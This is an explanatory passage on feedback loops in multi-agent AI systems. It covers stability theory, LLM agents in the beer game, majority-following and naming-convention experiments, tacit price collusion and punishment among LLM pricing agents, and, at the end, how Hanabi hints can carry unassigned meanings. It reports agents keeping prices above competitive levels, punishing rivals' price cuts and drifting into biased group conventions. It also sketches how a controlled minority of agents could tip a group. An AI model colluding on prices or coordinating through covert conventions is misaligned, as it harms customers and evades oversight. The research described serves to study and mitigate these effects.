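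Control engineers describe this with the gain of each component, which is the most by which it can multiply a change in its input. The shop's gain is 20 boxes per day and the warehouse's is 0.1 days per box, so their product is 2. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames developed in the 1960s, guarantees that a loop is stable if the product of its gains is below 1. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the gains and $d$ is the size of the original disturbance, the total effect is at most

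$$d + \gamma_1\gamma_2 d + (\gamma_1\gamma_2)^2 d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2}.$$

If the shop ordered only 5 extra boxes for each extra day, the product would be 0.5. The broken truck would then cause a total delay of at most two days, and things would go back to normal once the truck was repaired.

Software between the shop and the warehouse can enforce this. It stores the normal order and delivery time, and trims any order that exceeds the normal one by more than 5 boxes per extra day of delivery time. This structured interface prevents instability, but it has to check each order against the message that prompted it, which a schema's fixed cap on orders can't do.

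The guarantee still depends on the warehouse. If a second truck breaks down and every 10 boxes add three days, the product is 1.5 and the delays grow again. The software would also trim orders when customers really want more milk. And the condition is stricter than necessary, because it ignores cases where one component's response cancels out the other's.

With more than two components, engineers put all the gains in a matrix, and its largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) has to be below 1. The ten shops that competed for 400 boxes of milk failed this test. At that level of supply, a shop gets the 50 boxes it needs by ordering a seventh of what the other nine order in total. If the other nine each order one more box, any shop will order about 1.3 more.

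### Language models in the beer game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with a simulation called the beer game. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player sends one number, the quantity to order from the next player up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players pay for beer they store and for orders they can't fill on time.

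In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in any run | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
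| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Some of these teams had lower average costs than student teams. Without extra training, GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower and Qwen-3's were 77% lower. But in an unlucky run of the same game, a company that used GPT-5 mini could face costs more than twice the average.

Long and colleagues then fixed customer demand at 4 every week, so there was no outside disturbance to amplify. The retailer's orders differed only a little between runs, but the differences were larger further up the chain and grew as the weeks went on. They started with randomness in the models' answers. A small difference in one order changes the next player's stock, which changes that player's later orders.

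Asking a model for the same order many times and using the most common answer didn't solve the problem, even with 100 samples per order. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. For example, they overreact to unfilled orders and fail to account for beer that is already on its way. Any variation that remains after the vote also enters the chain and grows as before.

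Two changes to the interface did help. One gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed, which lowered costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Qwen-3. The budget limits the size of orders, not the gain, but it still stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing a very large order. The other told every agent what customers were buying that week, which lowered costs by 25%, 18% and 7% for the same models, respectively.

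But telling the agents about stock levels, or about beer on the way, helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. People seem to respond differently. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 study by Croson and Donohue in which sharing stock levels reduced the effect among human players. So designers can't assume that a field that helps people will also help language models.

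Changing the model itself improved Qwen-3's reliability the most. Long and colleagues trained one shared model on simulated games, using the experience of all four roles, and costs fell by 40%. When they trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, orders became only slightly steadier and extreme orders remained. This is a problem for real supply chains, where each company trains its own model and keeps its costs private.

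### The flash crash and the limits that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. A joint report that September by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the fall to a feedback loop between trading programs.

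A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

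Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands $v$ times. It then adds $v$ to the volume, which makes the program sell another $0.09v$ contracts. In this simplified model, the loop's gain exceeds 1 when $v$ is above about 11. The volume figure was accurate throughout. The program used high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, but much of that volume came from the same contracts being resold repeatedly.

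The operator of the futures exchange disputed this account, objecting that the program's sales were a small part of the day's trading. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. The two explanations are compatible, since fake orders could have helped start a fall that the programs then made worse.

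The futures market stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Regulators later built on this idea with a rule that, since 2013, has kept each US share from trading outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is usually 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule pauses the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day.

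These rules are structured interfaces in which the set of acceptable prices depends on recent trades. The band moves with the average, so it slows a price change without limiting its total size. A share can still lose half its value in steps, but people get time to notice and step in. The pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. It is hard to work out what a fund is worth when its shares aren't trading, so some funds traded far below the value of what they owned. Bad news can also trigger the limits, just as a runaway loop can. The market-wide pause took effect four times in March 2020, when investors had good reason to worry about the pandemic.

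### When agents follow the majority

Feedback can also arise when the messages are choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia study about the simplest case possible in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (Science Advances, 2026; preprinted in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*). Each agent holds one of two opinions with meaningless names such as "k" and "z", and half the group starts with each. The software repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their one-bit opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree.

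Most of the ten models tended to choose whatever opinion was more common. To describe this, let $m$ be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right],$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ is the "majority force", which measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$, the model in effect tosses a coin.

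Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first opinion, so $m$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an agent chooses that opinion 55% of the time. This is less than its current share of 60%, so the majority shrinks. If $\beta$ is 2, the agent chooses it 69% of the time and the majority grows. It stops growing when the agents' choices reproduce the split they see, which happens when

$$m = \tanh(\beta m).$$

For small $m$, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is almost equal to $\beta m$. If $\beta$ is below 1, any majority therefore shrinks until the agents are evenly split. If $\beta$ is above 1, an even split is unstable, and which side gains the majority is random. With $\beta = 2$, the majority settles at about 98% of the agents. The same equation describes how a simple magnet becomes magnetised as it cools.

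The threshold at 1 is the small-gain condition again. $\beta$ is the gain of the loop from the group's opinion to an agent's choice and back, so a slight majority dies out when $\beta$ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

For everyone to agree, $\beta$ has to be higher still. In a group that already agrees, each agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents can therefore expect $N e^{-2\beta}$ dissenters each time everyone has chosen once, and this is below one only if

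$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

That comes to about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the list got longer, so each could reliably reach agreement only in groups up to a certain size.

| Model | Largest group that reliably agrees |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 |

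Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed in the largest groups that De Marzo and colleagues tested. The two weakest models in one comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never agreed, even in groups of 50. In another simulation, where groups split whenever they failed to agree, 150 agents running Llama 3 70B kept splitting until the groups were small enough to agree.

### What newer models do

All ten of those models date from before 2025. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models, including some much newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities almost perfectly, whatever the group size. For a DeepSeek model, $\beta$ stayed at about 1.9. Itkin counts all three as having no size limit because $\beta$ never falls to 1. By the stricter test of full agreement, DeepSeek's limit would be only about 45 agents, although in larger groups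 about 97% would still end up on the same side.

Itkin also added one sentence to GPT-4o's prompt stating how many agents held each opinion. With this count, the model's majority force no longer fell as the group grew, and the size limit disappeared. A designer might add a similar summary field to a structured interface to make a long list easier to read, but here it made the group more likely to lock.

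It isn't clear why the limit exists. Itkin attributes it to the difficulty of reading a long list, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that the models could count such lists about equally well at any length. Both may be right. When Itkin asked GPT-4o directly which opinion was more common, it did well at every size, so it may not count carefully when asked for its own opinion. Itkin's study is a single-author preprint. Its limits for older models are much higher than the original ones (about 900 agents for GPT-4o, for example), and Itkin doesn't claim that the absolute values are reliable. The finding that some newer models lock at any size is more reliable, but it needs an independent test.

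### Agreeing on a name

Agents can also lock in when each one sees only its own partners, rather than the whole group as in De Marzo's experiment. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each pick a name from a fixed list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Agents remember only their last few encounters and aren't told that they belong to a larger group. Even so, whole groups settled on one name. The groups also favoured some names over others, even when a single agent with no memories chose each name equally often.

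Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this bias with four models and eleven pairs of words, several of which name social groups. Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes developed one that individual agents lacked, and sometimes reversed the agents' preference. Individual agents running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had nearly the same individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

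Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but larger groups settled on "African" more often. Groups of 3 did so 60% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72% of the time, and groups of 100 did so 98% of the time. In groups of 1,000, the outcome was practically certain. Depending on the model and the words, the group size needed for this certainty ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. A developer who tested groups of ten could therefore see varied outcomes that would disappear in the full system.

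The bias can come from how agents react to their memories. An agent may be equally likely to choose either of two words at first, but slightly quicker to return to one of them after a failed match. Testing the agent on every possible memory reveals this bias, which its first choice doesn't show. Agents in this game remember up to five encounters, each with four possible outcomes, so there are only 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues measured each model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with real models. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched the real agents.

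A two-word vocabulary and a short memory did not prevent the bias, but they made it possible to predict, which is a point in favour of structure. Prediction would be much harder with free text because the number of possible memories would be enormous. The narrow vocabulary doesn't seem to cause the bias. In a smaller experiment, agents could add a short explanation of their choice in ordinary language, and bias still appeared and grew with group size.

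### How a few agents can tip the group

A group that has locked onto one option can still change. Ashery and colleagues added agents that kept using a different name whatever their partners did. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched. Experiments with people suggest that about 25% of the group is enough, although estimates from real social changes range from 0.3% to 40%. For language models, the share needed depended strongly on the model and on the name.

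The majority-force equation gives a rough idea of why a minority can be enough. If a share $c$ of the agents never changes its opinion, the equation becomes

$$m = c + (1-c)\tanh(\beta m).$$

The old majority can't survive once $c$ exceeds about 16% with $\beta = 2$, or about 24% with $\beta = 3$. These figures come from the equation, not from an experiment, and they assume that every agent sees the whole group. But they suggest that someone who controlled a sixth of the agents might be able to change what the rest choose by sending only valid messages.

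### Harder cases and weaker loops

These experiments leave out most of what matters in real decisions. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that De Marzo's agents had no correct answer to find, no reward and no practical consequences. De Marzo told Öz that conformity alone can lead well-behaved agents into harmful collective states, but this experiment can't show that because neither option was harmful or wrong. A more informative experiment would give some agents good evidence for the minority option and test whether the others follow the evidence or the crowd. In the naming game, agreement is the goal, so the only surprise is which name wins. Pricing programs, by contrast, can earn more from some shared outcomes than from others.

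The groups were also unusually uniform, since every agent in a group ran the same model and any two agents could interact. A mixture of models might lock less easily because their biases could cancel out, but the results so far don't show this. Flint's four models are also fairly old, with the newest dating from early 2025.

Where agreement isn't the goal, designers can weaken the loop through the interface. The simplest way is to hide the other agents' choices until each agent has sent its own, which removes the feedback from that round, as a secret ballot does. If agents need to see some of what the others think, the software could show them the list for only a fraction $f$ of decisions. If agents choose evenly when they don't see it, the gain falls from $\beta$ to $f\beta$. For DeepSeek's value of 1.9, showing the list half the time gives a gain of 0.95, which is just low enough to prevent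 a lasting majority. For a model that follows even the slightest majority, $f$ would have to be close to zero, which is almost the same as hiding the list. Designers also have to measure $\beta$ again whenever they change the model, because the messages don't contain it.

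## Can agents raise prices together when they see only prices?

Designers can't hide sellers' prices from competitors, because customers have to see them before they buy. Setting a price is an action that affects how much a seller sells, but the price is also a signal that every competitor can read. So even an interface that lets a pricing agent send only one number leaves a permitted channel between sellers. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

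In laboratory markets, language models often reach such prices. How high the prices go depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and the other sellers. It is less clear why this happens, and in particular whether the agents keep prices high because a competitor would punish a cut.

### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and three other economists. Suppose two shops each sell their own brand of milk, and every box costs them $1. Each day both shops set a price at the same time, and 100 customers choose between the first brand, the second brand and buying nothing. If the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first shop sells

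$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

boxes, where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. A cheaper brand attracts more customers, but some stay with the other brand.

The competitive price in this market is $1.47. If both shops charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is $1.92, which is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

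| Prices | First shop's daily profit | Second shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| First charges $1.66, second charges $1.92 | $41.17 | $20.08 |

The last row shows the temptation to cheat, since $1.66 is the first shop's most profitable reply to $1.92.

Researchers usually summarise the outcome with a profit index,

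$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\pi$ is the observed profit, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. If each shop earns $28 a day, the index is $(28-22.29)/(33.75-22.29)$, or about 0.5, so the shops have gained half of what a monopoly would add. An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

A low index doesn't always mean low prices, though. If both shops charged $2.30, many customers would stop buying milk and the index would be about 0.2. It would also be about 0.2 if both charged $1.53, which is much better for customers.

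### How punishment can keep prices high

If the shops competed only once, each would have a reason to undercut the other. But they compete every day, so a shop has to consider what its competitor will do tomorrow. Suppose both charge $1.92 and the first shop cuts its price to $1.66. It gains $7.42 that day. If the second shop responds with a price war, in which both end up charging $1.47, the first shop loses $11.46 each day the war lasts. Even one day of war makes the cut a mistake if the shop cares about tomorrow's profit nearly as much as today's.

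Let $C$ be the daily profit when both keep the high price, $D$ the profit from undercutting for a day, and $N$ the competitive profit. Let $\delta$ be how much a shop values tomorrow's dollar compared with today's. If a price cut leads to a permanent war, cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-N},$$

which is about 0.39 in the example. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a condition of this form for a market in which each seller can choose between only two prices, one high and one low. An interface that reduced every price to a single bit would therefore still allow tacit collusion in theory. The sellers don't need to give particular prices a secret meaning either, because the price cut is itself the punishment.

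They do need to notice when someone cheats. If a seller detects a cut with probability $\rho$, the condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-N)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the threshold in the example rises from 0.39 to about 0.87. Hiding competitors' prices from the agents should therefore make collusion harder. But a seller can also learn about a price cut from its own sales. When the first shop cuts its price to $1.66, the second shop's sales drop from 36 boxes to 22, which it would probably notice without seeing the other price.

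Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn this kind of behaviour by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of scores for the prices it could charge, given what both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, and it updates the scores based on the profit it earns. The programs never exchanged messages, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both later returned to the high price.

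Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained similar programs and then forced one of them to cut its price for one period. In the next period the other program cut its price by 1.3 times as much, and the forced cut lost money. This is clear evidence of punishment. But many economists doubted that Q-learning mattered much in practice, because it needs long training and competitors can exploit programs that use it.

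### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, results last updated in August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested agents that need no such training. They put two language models in Calvano's market for 300 periods. In each period, each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It didn't know the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer program. The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

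Fish and colleagues told all agents to maximise long-run profit, and told none to cooperate or avoid price wars. They tested two prompts. In the first, they added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged the agent to experiment and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times.

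Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits were close to the monopoly level, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. With the second, the average price was $1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55. The wording mattered even though it gave the agents no new information. Agents with the first prompt already knew that lower prices sell more, since they said so every time Fish and colleagues asked.

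GPT-5.2, a much newer model, charged an average of $1.79 with the first prompt, and its profit index was about 0.43. If both sellers had charged $1.79 throughout, the index would have been about 0.9, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or between sellers. The effect still appears after two years of progress in language models, but this result doesn't suggest that it has become stronger.

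Fish and colleagues think fear of price wars is part of the explanation. To test this, they returned to early points in the GPT-4 runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. These changes are small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that such thoughts can affect what an agent charges.

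Fish and colleagues also found that each agent tended to follow its competitor's price. With the first prompt, if the competitor charged 10 cents less in one period, the agent charged about 1 cent less in the next. This effect was weaker with the second prompt. They consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment.

A similar effect can occur in auctions, where bidders profit by keeping bids low. In another experiment, two agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, and the highest bidder paid its own bid. Competition should leave them almost no profit. Agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

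### When the sellers differ

Two copies of the same model may be unusually good at predicting each other. Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices persist when the sellers differ. They built their agents on an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ran each combination of agents ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. They instructed patient agents to value future profits at $\delta = 0.95$ and short-sighted agents to value them at $\delta = 0$.

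| Sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
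| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |

Differences in patience and in access to data both lowered prices, as the theory predicts. The result for data access is the most relevant to interfaces, because designers can withhold past prices from an agent. Withholding them from one agent removed about two thirds of the price increase. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

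Fish and colleagues had found that the average price stayed at $1.69 when they told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. This instruction is milder than telling agents to ignore the future completely, so the two results are compatible.

Economists expect collusion to be harder with more sellers, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that it broke down with five. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they compare all of these prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. If customers choose in the same way however many brands there are, the competitive price falls as sellers enter, which changes the picture:

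| Patient sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

By this comparison, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did, and five still charged noticeably more than the competitive price. But prices were less stable with more sellers. Two sellers took about 195 periods to settle on similar prices, four took 542, and five never did.

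Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from different companies in markets with four sellers and ran each combination 20 times. The models were inexpensive and used little or no reasoning: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each agent replied in a fixed JSON format with a price between 0 and 5 and two short notes to itself. The monopoly price in these markets is $2.05. The software could read all but 64 of the 176,000 replies, so almost none of the results were due to malformed replies.

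| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

A negative index can result from excessively high prices as well as from fierce competition. In the market with four GPT agents, the index was negative because prices had drifted so far above the monopoly level that they reduced the sellers' profits. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, much as groups of agents can settle on an arbitrary name.

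Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was more competitive, but even this result stayed significant on only one of Lee's two tests after correction for multiple comparisons. Prices depended more on which models took part. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped changing, so markets with Gemini tended to stay high.

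The agents that kept prices high didn't benefit most from them. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged $1.85 and had a profit index of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged $1.79 and had an index of 0.87. After the first 30 periods, when a competitor undercut a Gemini agent, it lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude agents did so only 18% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that fear of punishment keeps prices high. With 100 customers, a seller could raise its profit from about $20 to $34 by cutting its price from $2.05 to $1.50 while the other three kept theirs. Many of these agents passed up such gains even though their competitors probably wouldn't have retaliated.

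### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu argue that high prices alone don't show collusion, because collusion requires sellers to punish those who cheat. They test for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and comparing its competitor's behaviour in the copy and the original. The two versions use the same random numbers as far as possible, so the cut should be the only important difference. If both agents charge $1.81 and the test lowers one agent's price to $1.63, a competitor that matches the cut will charge $1.63 in the next period.

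A seller that lowers its price after a rival's cut isn't necessarily punishing the rival. A seller that maximizes only today's profit would also lower its price, by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar of the cut, because its own most profitable price has fallen. Tran and Yu therefore look for a stronger reaction, and for evidence that the cut is unprofitable for the rival. One of Fish and colleagues' arguments relied on their agents' prices following each other, but it is weakened because Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that considered only the current period and so had no reason to punish a rival.

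Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals' price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 runs, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. Most of the other models seemed to follow fixed rules. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which shouldn't affect a sensible seller, six of seven agents changed their prices relative to the benchmarks. What the agents write isn't a reliable guide to how they set prices, since most of those that wrote about price wars never fought one.

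Tran and Yu built two pairs of small models that nobody could have told apart by their prices, though only one pair punished price cuts. They trained one model against a seller that always copied its last price and another against a seller that often undercut it, then paired each model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, neither agent reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so cutting would have been profitable. In the second, the other agent matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money. This punishment was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Only four of nine training runs produced an agent that enforced high prices.

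The test forces a single price cut for one period, so it would miss an agent that punishes only repeated cuts. Tran and Yu's versions of the Fish experiment also lasted only 100 to 150 periods instead of 300, and two of the GPT-5.2 runs were still changing when they ended.

If no agent punishes price cuts, prices may be high because the agents haven't learned how to compete. Lee notes that several economists raised this objection to the Q-learning results, arguing that programs can get stuck at high prices because they don't explore enough. Tran and Yu found a clear case in a market where programs trade an asset and can collude by placing smaller orders than they would under competition. Q-learning programs went 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, but none reacted when another traded more aggressively. Programs that ignored the future, and so couldn't be influenced by the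 threat of punishment, placed even smaller orders.

The cause was bad luck during training. A large order sometimes lost money because of random events, so the programs gave large orders a low score and stopped trying them. When Tran and Yu also let the programs update the scores of orders they hadn't placed, the effect disappeared.

Customers pay too much in either case, so Keppo and colleagues focus on prices and leave the agents' reasons aside. But the reasons matter for predictions, because a competitor that learns well could bring prices down by undercutting the others if high prices come from poor learning, but would lose money by trying if they come from punishment. Better models might therefore reduce the problem of poor learning and make the problem of punishment worse. The only untrained model that punished price cuts was a strong one, which is suggestive, but one model is not enough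 to establish a trend.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied places where two stations compete and found that margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. We would expect this if the programs keep prices high together. If the software just set prices better, or consistently charged too much, one station's adoption should probably have had some effect too.

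The result still doesn't show that the programs punish price cuts. Software can also raise prices without learning, by reacting faster than a human could, because a station gains little from a price cut that its competitor matches within minutes. The study also concerns older pricing software, and there is no comparable evidence for language models yet. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced much public data.

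### What lowers the prices

A type can at least limit how high prices go. If Lee's agents had been unable to charge more than $2, no market could have frozen at $3.00. But whoever sets the limit needs a good estimate of the competitive price, and the agents may treat the limit as a suggested price. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompts of their trained agents, most of the agents started by charging it.

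Designers can also change the instructions. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini agents responded to a prompt telling them to avoid collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a similar warning with two stronger measures. It tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. Without intervention, 76% of runs with the first prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the second. About 5% of runs with the first prompt exceeded the monopoly price, so there was less to correct than in the original GPT-4 experiment.

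The warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. The second measure deducted expected damages from the sellers' profits. It brought prices with the first prompt close to the competitive level and removed the significant difference between the two prompts. The third measure added another active seller, which Garra calls a random entrant. It had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive level for that larger market.

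Damages work because they grow with the overcharge, while a fixed fine does not. In the milk example, each shop at the monopoly price sells about 36 boxes a day for 45 cents more than the competitive price, which overcharges customers by roughly $16.50 and earns the shop an extra $11.46 in profit. If a court awards three times the overcharge, the chance of having to pay must be at least 23% before monopoly pricing earns less than competition. In an experiment, the software can calculate the overcharge exactly and deduct the expected damages every day. A real court would have to estimate what the competitive price would have been, and competition law generally requires an agreement, which tacit collusion lacks.

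*Institutional AI* (2026) tests a more general approach. It uses a public "governance graph" to impose rules and sanctions from outside the agents instead of restricting their message types. Its sellers choose how much of each of several products to supply, and earlier research found that language models in such markets divide the products between them. According to Lee, the experiment used pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, with 90 runs for each form of governance. External enforcement reduced collusion, but a prohibition in the prompt did not. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

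Prompt warnings had some effect in two of these experiments and none in the third, while changing the sellers' incentives worked in both experiments that tried it. But enforcement requires software that can detect collusion from the sellers' behaviour. That may be easier when sellers visibly stop supplying a product than when two shops charge $1.80 for milk, which could also reflect higher costs.

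## Can permitted symbols acquire meanings nobody assigned?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game whose rules control almost everything players may tell each other. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. The cards have five colours and ranks from 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. A third wrong play ends the game with a score of zero. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or spend one of a few shared tokens on a hint. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand, such as "these two are blue". It must be true and apply to at least one card.

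Hints in the card game Hanabi must be true, which makes them a stricter interface than a schema, which usually can't check whether a message is true. Even so, *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of five players can use a single hint to tell all four teammates what to do, although the hint officially concerns only one of them.

### One hint, four instructions

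The method comes from a puzzle in which five people each wear a red or blue hat and have to guess their own hat's colour, seeing only the other hats. If the first person to guess says "blue" whenever they see an odd number of blue hats, everyone else can work out their own hat's colour.

In Hanabi, a player's best move takes the place of the hat's colour. The players agree in advance on a number for each move and for each kind of hint:

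| Number | As a move | As a hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play card 1 | Rank hint to the next player |
| 1 | Play card 2 | Rank hint to the player two seats away |
| 2 | Play card 3 | Rank hint to the player three seats away |
| 3 | Play card 4 | Rank hint to the player four seats away |
| 4 | Discard card 1 | Colour hint to the next player |
| 5 | Discard card 2 | Colour hint to the player two seats away |
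| 6 | Discard card 3 | Colour hint to the player three seats away |
| 7 | Discard card 4 | Colour hint to the player four seats away |

Suppose Ann gives a hint, and Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve sit clockwise from her. She works out each teammate's best move by rules that they all know, and each move has a number. Ben should play card 1 (0), Cara should discard card 1 (4), Dev should play card 1 (0), and Eve should play card 3 (2). Ann adds these numbers and gets 6. (If the sum were 8 or more, she would divide by 8 and use the remainder.) The number 6 stands for a colour hint to the player three seats clockwise, so she names a colour that Dev holds.

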